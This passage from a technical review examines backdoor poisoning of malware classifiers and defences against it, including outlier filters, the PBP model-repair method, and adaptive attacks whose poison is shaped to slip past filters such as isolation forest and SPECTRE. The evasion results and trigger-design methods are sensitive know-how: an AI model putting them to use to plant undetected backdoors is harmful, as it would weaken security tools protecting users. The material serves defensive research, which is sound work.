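DUBIOUS, an earlier method from the same laboratory, caught 96% of the poisoned traffic, but its overall error rate was 32%, mostly because it also flagged harmless traffic. The error rate was 72% on the unfamiliar Gmail traffic, which shows how much drift can matter.

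For Android, Yudin and colleagues used about 152,000 apps from the same collection and period as Yang and colleagues, and poisoned 2% of the data. Inputs with a trigger again changed most on average, followed by malware from families missing from the training data. The study gives no detection rate or false positive rate for Android, so these results can't be compared with those of other defences. The test is also slow because it altered each app 10,000 times at every stage.

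STRIP uses the opposite sign, flagging inputs whose prediction hardly changes when they are disturbed. It relies on the trigger surviving the disturbance, while this test overwrites the features most likely to contain the trigger. The test might work better on Jigsaw Puzzle than on a universal backdoor, because disturbing the family's own features could also break the trigger. Yudin and colleagues discuss Jigsaw Puzzle but don't test it.

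Even a good result would not mean that the test could clean a training set. Removing the trigger from malware exposes it as malware, but a poisoned harmless app is still harmless without the trigger, so the model's classification may hardly change and the app could enter the next training set.

### Repairing a model with PBP

*PBP* is designed for companies that can't filter the training data because they bought the model from a supplier or no longer have the data. Nguyen (2025), its lead author, explains in a presentation that backdoors are hard to detect because the defender knows neither the trigger nor the target. The method doesn't try to identify either. It works only on neural networks with batch-normalisation layers, and it needs full access to the model and a small set of clean, correctly labelled files.

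Batch-normalisation layers keep the numbers passing through a network on a steady scale. To do this, they store the mean and variance of what they received during training, including any poisoned files. A backdoor distorts these values because certain neurons respond very differently when the trigger is present. PBP uses the stored values in two stages:

- **Finding suspect neurons.** PBP trains a new network on the clean files and pushes its means and variances towards those stored in the old one. In theory, the new network has to rebuild part of the backdoor to match them. PBP marks the 5% of neurons that receive the strongest training signals as suspects.
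- **Retraining the old network.** PBP adds random noise to the old network's weights and trains it further on the clean files. In every other round, it also makes an update that moves the suspect neurons in the reverse of the usual direction, so that they unlearn instead of learning.

The table shows the results with a clean set equal to 10% of the training data. The Android backdoor is Jigsaw Puzzle in feature space, which protects the Kuguo family, and the Windows backdoor is the blended attack.

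| Poisoning rate | Android: ASR before / after | Android: clean accuracy before / after | Windows: ASR before / after | Windows: clean accuracy before / after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 82.9% / 3.8% | 98.5% / 96.8% | 99.2% / 17.8% | 99.0% / 96.6% |
| 1% | 99.9% / 13.3% | 98.6% / 96.9% | 98.8% / 15.4% | 98.9% / 96.5% |
| 2% | 99.5% / 4.7% | 98.6% / 96.6% | 99.4% / 17.8% | 99.0% / 96.6% |
| 5% | 99.7% / 0.9% | 98.6% / 96.9% | 99.4% / 17.6% | 99.0% / 96.4% |

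(The repaired Windows models have identical results at 0.5% and 2%, to two decimal places, so one row may be a copying error.)

Training the poisoned Android model further on clean files left the ASR at 82% or higher, so the extra steps matter. They also lower accuracy, which *PBP* attributes to harmless files that the repaired model flags as malware. On Android at the 0.5% poisoning rate, that would be about 2% of all harmless apps, on top of those the model already flagged. Twenty more rounds of ordinary training brought accuracy back to 98.2%, with an ASR of 5.7%. At the higher poisoning rates, accuracy recovered only to about 97.5%.

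### Are selective backdoors easier to repair?

The lower ASRs on Android are weak evidence for *PBP*'s description of family-selective backdoors as "more fragile" than universal ones, because the two attacks depended on poisoning to different degrees. An Android model trained on clean data passed only 0.01% of Kuguo malware carrying the trigger, so the backdoor's success came almost entirely from the poisoning. Most of the Windows attack's success didn't require a backdoor, since a clean model already passed 70% of malware carrying that attack's trigger.

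PBP nevertheless lowered the Windows ASR to between 15% and 18%, far below the clean model's 70%, so it did more than undo the poisoning. The repaired model was more likely to label any file as malware, which fits with the extra false positives.

The Android result also indicates that, for this Kuguo trigger in feature space, almost none of Jigsaw Puzzle's success comes from the trigger looking harmless even to a clean model. The larger triggers in working apps could behave differently.

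It is less clear how selective the repaired backdoors were. *PBP* doesn't report how often the Kuguo trigger worked on other families, and Yang and colleagues' Kuguo trigger already worked on 41% of other malware. The attacks PBP was tested on used 5 to 50 times as many poisoned apps, which may have made them less selective.

A repair method that works at 0.5% may also fail at 0.1%. Feature shift tuning, a method from image research, cut the Kuguo ASR to below 2% when the attacker poisoned 2% or 5% of the data. At 0.5% and 1%, it left the ASR at 81% and 99% respectively. PBP's own results show no steady trend, but the lowest rate still involved about 500 poisoned apps, so they are weak evidence about a backdoor made with 100.

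### What the clean set has to contain

Kuguo is a favourable test family because it is so common. A random tenth of the training data would contain about 190 Kuguo apps but only about three from Mobisec. If PBP needs examples of the protected family, it could fail on Mobisec even though it worked on Kuguo, and no published test covers a second family.

There is some evidence that the choice of malware in the clean set matters. The training data contained 323 families. The ASR after the repair was 100% when the clean set included malware from only three of them, and 0.6% when it included about 30. The clean set also needs enough malware overall, since the ASR was 49% with one malicious app for every 100 harmless ones and 0.1% with four per 100. These tests all used a poisoning rate of 5%.

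The size of the clean set mainly affected accuracy. With only 983 clean apps, 1% of the training data, PBP still reduced the ASR to 4% or less at every poisoning rate, but accuracy on clean apps fell to between 91.3% and 95.7%, which makes the low ASR much less impressive. A model that labelled everything benign would score about 90%. If all the additional errors were false alarms, the repaired model with 91.3% accuracy would wrongly flag an extra 8% of harmless apps.

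### What repair leaves in place

PBP never identifies the poisoned files, so they stay in the company's collection. The backdoor can return in any new model trained on that collection, so the company has to repair each one and lose accuracy each time. A filter that found the files could let the company delete them permanently and might also reveal which accounts had submitted them.

The company doesn't learn the trigger or the protected family either, so it can't search its customers' computers for malware that has already used the backdoor, and it can't check whether the repair worked. Researchers can measure the ASR after a repair because they planted the trigger. A company would see slightly worse performance on clean files whether the repair removed a backdoor, missed one or changed a model that never had one.

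The clean set can also be a weak point. *PBP* reports that its method works when the defender reuses training files for the repair, but it assumes those files are clean and leaves poisoned ones to future research. If a company drew a random tenth of a training set containing 100 poisoned apps, it would pick about ten of them. The repair would then include examples that teach the model the trigger again, unless a filter had removed them first. Severi and colleagues' shorter paper suggests combining their filter with defences that act during or after training, but leaves the design to future work.

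## How far do detection rates fall when the attacker anticipates the filter?

Most of the detection rates so far come from attacks whose designers took no account of the filter. A real attacker can download the same filters and try them on the poisoned files before submitting anything. Researchers call such an attacker adaptive, but the word covers very different amounts of effort:

| Type of attack | What the attacker does about the filter |
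|---|---|
| Fixed | Nothing |
| Ordinary-looking | Makes the poisoned files resemble clean ones, without using a particular filter |
| Filter-tested | Tries several attacks on a known filter and keeps one that it misses |
| Filter-optimised | Adjusts the poison itself until the filter accepts it |

In tests by Severi and colleagues, isolation forest caught all the poison from the rare-value attack, which is not designed to evade a filter, and almost none from the blended attack, whose poison looks like ordinary data. The attack by Xin and colleagues is not designed to evade a filter either. It repeatedly queries the classifier, but only to strengthen the backdoor. An attacker who split a malware family to defeat family-by-family checks would be anticipating the defence more directly, but nobody has measured how well that works against a detector.

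### One trigger, eight sets of values

Utomo and colleagues made the closest measurement for malware classifiers. They trained LightGBM on 120,000 files from the 2018 version of EMBER and on 208,000 64-bit Windows programs from EMBER2024, with 1% of the data poisoned. The trigger used a fixed set of features in each dataset, 17 in the first and 19 in the second, and only their values varied. They tested eight ways of choosing the values, of which three are the rare-value, neutral-value and blended methods of Severi and colleagues and five are new.

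Isolation forest then examined 32 selected features and discarded 2% of the files. The table shows the average results of three runs in which the attacker poisoned malware-like goodware.

| How the attacker chose the values | EMBER 2018: ASR | EMBER 2018: poison recall | EMBER2024: ASR | EMBER2024: poison recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare-value | 97.94% | 100% | 99.14% | 100% |
| Neutral-value | 98.87% | 99.71% | 99.04% | 100% |
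| Benign-leaning | 88.74% | 98.63% | 93.39% | 99.01% |
| Benign-leaning, limited by frequency | 95.35% | 90.33% | 95.79% | 78.87% |
| Fixed percentile | 93.74% | 6.33% | 92.73% | 29.09% |
| Co-occurrence | 79.33% | 1.13% | 98.85% | 10.34% |
| Blended | 86.86% | 0.00% | 72.34% | 2.57% |
| Typical goodware | 42.66% | 0.00% | 67.19% | 0.00% |

The co-occurrence method is a variant of the neutral-value method that also favours values found together in goodware. Switching from the neutral-value method to the co-occurrence method cut the filter's recall from 99.71% to 1.13% on EMBER 2018 and from 100% to 10.34% on EMBER2024. Since the filter discarded 2% of the files, its recall against the co-occurrence trigger was below chance on EMBER 2018 and about five times chance on EMBER2024.

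The attacker gave up little attack success in exchange for the lower detection recall. The attack success rate (ASR) hardly changed on EMBER2024. It fell by 20 percentage points on EMBER 2018, but the co-occurrence result had a standard deviation of 19 points, so the true drop could be much smaller or larger. The fall in recall is far too large to be due to chance.

The apparent size of the fall also depends on which attack is the baseline. The blended attack is six years old, and on EMBER 2018 it had lower recall and a higher average ASR than the co-occurrence attack. A comparison that started from the blended attack would show no fall in recall. The new methods are stronger mainly on EMBER2024, where the co-occurrence trigger got 99% of malware past the classifier, compared with 72% for the blended trigger.

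Two other filters showed the same pattern. Spectral Signatures, which also discarded 2%, found 59% to 98% of the poison from the rare-value and neutral-value attacks, but only 0.8% to 9.8% from the co-occurrence and fixed-percentile attacks. HDBSCAN found 64% to 77% from the first pair of attacks and 27% to 44% from the second. The lower HDBSCAN range may be no better than chance, because the filter discarded 31% to 46% of the goodware in the tests by Severi and colleagues, and discarding that much at random would find just as much poison.

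None of the eight methods tests its attack against a filter, so each attack is at most designed to look ordinary. An attacker who did test against isolation forest would pick the co-occurrence trigger because the filter missed it, although eight candidates is a small search. Utomo and colleagues made a similar choice when they tried three percentiles and reported the one with the strongest and most consistent results.

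### Which way do the limits cut?

The values came from simple rules. An attack that searched for values that isolation forest would score as normal might do better. Recall on EMBER 2018 can hardly go lower, so any gain there would have to come from a higher ASR. Recall on EMBER2024 could still fall somewhat.

Utomo and colleagues measured the ASR before filtering and did not report it for models retrained on the filtered data, so their results overstate how much ASR an attacker loses by hiding the poison from the filter. On EMBER 2018, isolation forest would remove nearly all the poison from the neutral-value attack, but at most 14 poisoned files from the co-occurrence attack. At least 590 would remain, so the co-occurrence attack's ASR would probably stay close to 79%. That would almost certainly be the higher ASR of the two after filtering, although it was 20 points lower before.

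The experiment by Utomo and colleagues favours the attacker in two other ways. They took the trigger values from the defender's own training data, and an attacker with a different collection of files might pick values that are less typical of that data. They also changed numbers in feature vectors without building working programs. Xin and colleagues point out that triggers designed in feature space can lose effectiveness in executable files, whose format restricts what can change. Editing one property of a program may also alter others, which could give a filter more to detect. Using only features that an attacker could plausibly edit reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

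The filter's 2% budget was large enough to remove every poisoned file, so the low recall against the evasive triggers wasn't due to a lack of budget. The large budget also helped the filter reach nearly 100% recall against the older triggers. If the budget and the poisoning rate are percentages of the same set of files, a 0.5% budget would have capped recall at 50%, and the fall would have looked half as large.

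LightGBM was the only model tested. Isolation forest examines the files and not the model, so its recall should be similar for any classifier if the defender keeps the same 32 features, but the attack success rate could be quite different. All the backdoors were universal and used at least 600 poisoned files, though ordinary feature values should hide fewer files at least as well.

### Poison optimised to pass the filter

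The clearest example of an attack optimised to evade filters comes from outside malware research. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) tested five outlier filters protecting linear classifiers. Each filter discarded the most unusual 5% of each class, using measures such as a sample's distance from the class average, its distance from its nearest neighbours, or how badly a model fitted it. The attacker could add poison equal to 3% of the clean data.

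The filters stopped every older attack tested. New attacks designed to evade them exploited two weaknesses. A filter that looks for isolated samples accepts poisoned samples placed close together, because each has near neighbours. A filter that limits distance from the class average accepts poisoned samples placed just inside the limit. With any one of the five filters in place, the strongest attack raised the error rate from 3% to 24% for a spam classifier and from 12% to 29% for a film review classifier.

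The damage depended heavily on the data. The error of a classifier that separated photographs of dogs and fish rose from 1% to 8%, while one that separated handwritten 1s from 7s was barely affected. Earlier work had proved that two of the filters were enough to protect the digit classifier at low poisoning rates. Koh and colleagues suspect that the text classifiers were easier to attack because they have more features and their classes are harder to separate. Malware classifiers also have thousands of features, but their classes separate well, so it isn't obvious whether they would be as easy to attack as the text classifiers.

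These attacks lower a model's overall accuracy rather than plant a backdoor. The attacker also chose the labels and knew the training data, test data and model. A clean-label attacker has less freedom, but a backdoor requires a much smaller change to the model than a 20-point rise in errors does. The study reports error rates, not poison recall, so its results can't be compared directly with those of Utomo and colleagues.

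One response was to use defences that don't depend on the poison looking unusual. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) lists several such training methods, including combining many models and limiting how much each sample can influence the model. DP-SGD takes the second approach. It disabled the backdoor of Tian and colleagues but made the network much less accurate. Another response was to build better filters, such as SPECTRE, which estimates the normal spread of a class in a way that a few poisoned samples can't easily distort.

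### Removing the separation that filters look for

SPECTRE, Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering all assume that a poisoned network represents clean and poisoned samples differently, a property called latent separation. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, designed two attacks to remove this difference. They arranged the poisoned images so that the network had to combine the trigger with the rest of the picture.

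The experiments used CIFAR-10, with 150 falsely labelled images, about 0.3% of the training set. The table compares six existing attacks with the two new ones. Its last column gives the attack success rate (ASR) after filtering and retraining. Without a filter, the ASR was 76.5% and 97.5%.

| Filter | Poison recall, six existing attacks | Poison recall, two new attacks | Clean loss, two new attacks | ASR after filtering, two new attacks |
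|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral Signatures | 54% to 98% | 13.3%, 10.0% | 4.5%, 4.5% | 62.0%, 93.1% |
| Activation Clustering | 0% to 100% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 76.0%, 97.5% |
| SCAn | 0% to 100% | 0%, 0% | 1.2%, 0% | 78.2%, 97.5% |
| SPECTRE | 96% to 100% | 6.9%, 0% | 0.5%, 0.5% | 69.0%, 94.8% |

SPECTRE's recall fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. Its lift against the first new attack was still about 14 because it removed so few clean images, but the backdoor kept most of its strength. Qi and colleagues targeted an assumption that several filters share and tested the parts of their attack against SPECTRE, so "filter-tested" is the best description of the attacks.

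Even when an ordinary attack used only 50 poisoned images, SPECTRE removed 84% of them, and the ASR after retraining was 9%. The new attacks became easier to detect as the number of poisoned images approached 1,000, or 2% of the training set. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) is more demanding than most papers because its attackers know exactly how the defence works. But it tests them at a poisoning rate of 5%, where an attack that borrows the method of Qi and colleagues may be easier to detect.

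The attacks need false labels, so they don't transfer directly to clean-label poisoning of malware classifiers. Clean-label attackers may not need these attacks, since the filters that rely on latent separation already did badly against ordinary attacks on security data.

Much the same team, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), proposed a remedy in *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*. They argue that a defender should create a difference between poisoned and clean samples rather than wait for one to appear. Their method, Confusion Training, trains a network on the suspect data together with a small, randomly labelled clean set. The random labels stop the network from learning what normally distinguishes the classes, but they leave the link between the trigger and its label intact because the clean set doesn't contain the trigger. A sample is therefore suspicious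 if the network still predicts its training label.

They tested the method on 14 attacks and four datasets, including EMBER, and report that it did better than 14 other defences. The signal should be weaker in malware classification, which has only two classes, because a confused network would agree with about half the labels by chance, compared with a tenth for CIFAR-10. The method also needs a trusted set of clean data, and Koh and colleagues warn that clean-label poison could get into that set too.

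### Using several filters, or keeping the filter secret

Abbasi and colleagues recommend layered defences, but the results of Utomo and colleagues limit how much these could help against the co-occurrence attack. Even if isolation forest, HDBSCAN and Spectral Signatures caught entirely different files, they would remove at most 55% of the poison on EMBER 2018 and 64% on EMBER2024, leaving at least 270 and 370 poisoned files respectively. Nobody has tested whether that many files are enough to implant this trigger. A company running all three filters would also lose the clean files that each one discards.

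Adding filters helps most when they detect different things. These three all flag unusual feature values, so a trigger with ordinary values is hard for any of them to detect. Abad and colleagues similarly recommend testing with attacks that hide in different ways rather than many that hide in the same way. A method that repairs the trained model, such as *PBP*, would add more variety than a fourth outlier filter.

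Keeping the choice of filter secret has the same weakness. Koh and colleagues designed their poison to pass all five filters, so their attacker didn't need to know which one the defender had picked. They tested the filters only one at a time. Secrecy about the model was more useful. When the defender trained the classifier in a way the attacker had not expected, only the filter based on training loss greatly reduced the damage.

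Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, tested directly whether a defender gains by switching filters. Their attack changes 3% of the labels in CIFAR-10 and leaves every image unchanged. This is the reverse of clean-label poisoning, but the question about switching is the same. One filter compares each image with the average of each class, and the other counts how many of an image's nearest neighbours have a different label.

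The average-based filter gave better protection against the normal attack. The researchers then gave the attacker the defender's scoring code, which let it choose label changes with low suspicion scores. Against this attack, the average-based filter found only 1.4% of the false labels, while the neighbour-based filter found 58.5% of the same labels. The attack is only partly filter-optimised, because the attacker could choose which labels to change but could not redesign the rest of the attack.

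Switching filters can raise recall substantially while doing much less to protect the retrained model. In a test where each filter discarded 5% of the data, switching to the neighbour-based filter raised recall from 28% to 45% but lowered the ASR only from 24.2% to 22.2%, too small a drop to distinguish from no change with three runs. When the attacker had targeted the neighbour-based filter instead, switching to the other one raised the ASR from 13.8% to 15.8%.

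The defender could also randomise the filter's settings, but nobody seems to have tested this properly against malware backdoors. Isolation forest already makes its cuts at random, yet its recall against the co-occurrence attack on EMBER 2018 stayed within a few points of zero. Randomly changing which features the filter examines could expose a trigger that the attacker had disguised in only some of them, but would do little against one whose values are all common. A random threshold might be more useful, because an attacker who doesn't know the threshold has to leave a safety margin. Koh and colleagues note that a cautious margin generally makes the attack less effective.

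### How much does hiding cost the attacker?

A filter can be useful even if it catches nothing, because getting past it restricts the attacker. In Dey and Islam's study, the normal attack had an attack success rate (ASR) of 95% for the pair of classes in the switching test. When the attacker had to keep the suspicion scores low, the ASR was below about 30% even if the defender discarded no data, so the restriction protected the model far more than the filtering did.

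For another pair of classes, a changed label on any image could be detected from most of its neighbours. An attacker who had to avoid detectable changes therefore had no suitable images to relabel, and the ASR fell from 99.9% to 0.2%.

Malware authors can edit only some of a file's features, because a poisoned file has to remain a working program. Utomo and colleagues tested a co-occurrence attack that respects this limit and also tries to look ordinary. The backdoor was fairly weak when the attack used randomly chosen goodware, reaching an ASR of 29% on EMBER 2018 and 11% on EMBER2024. Using malware-like goodware with the same editable features raised the ASR to 79% and 99%.

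Real files therefore limit the attacker less than they seemed to in the first tests of the blended attack. A defender can tighten those limits with subspace compression, one of the few malware defences that researchers have tested against an attacker who knew about it. But compression targets rare values, so it would do little to weaken a trigger made of common ones. No one appears to have tested compression against the co-occurrence or blended attack.
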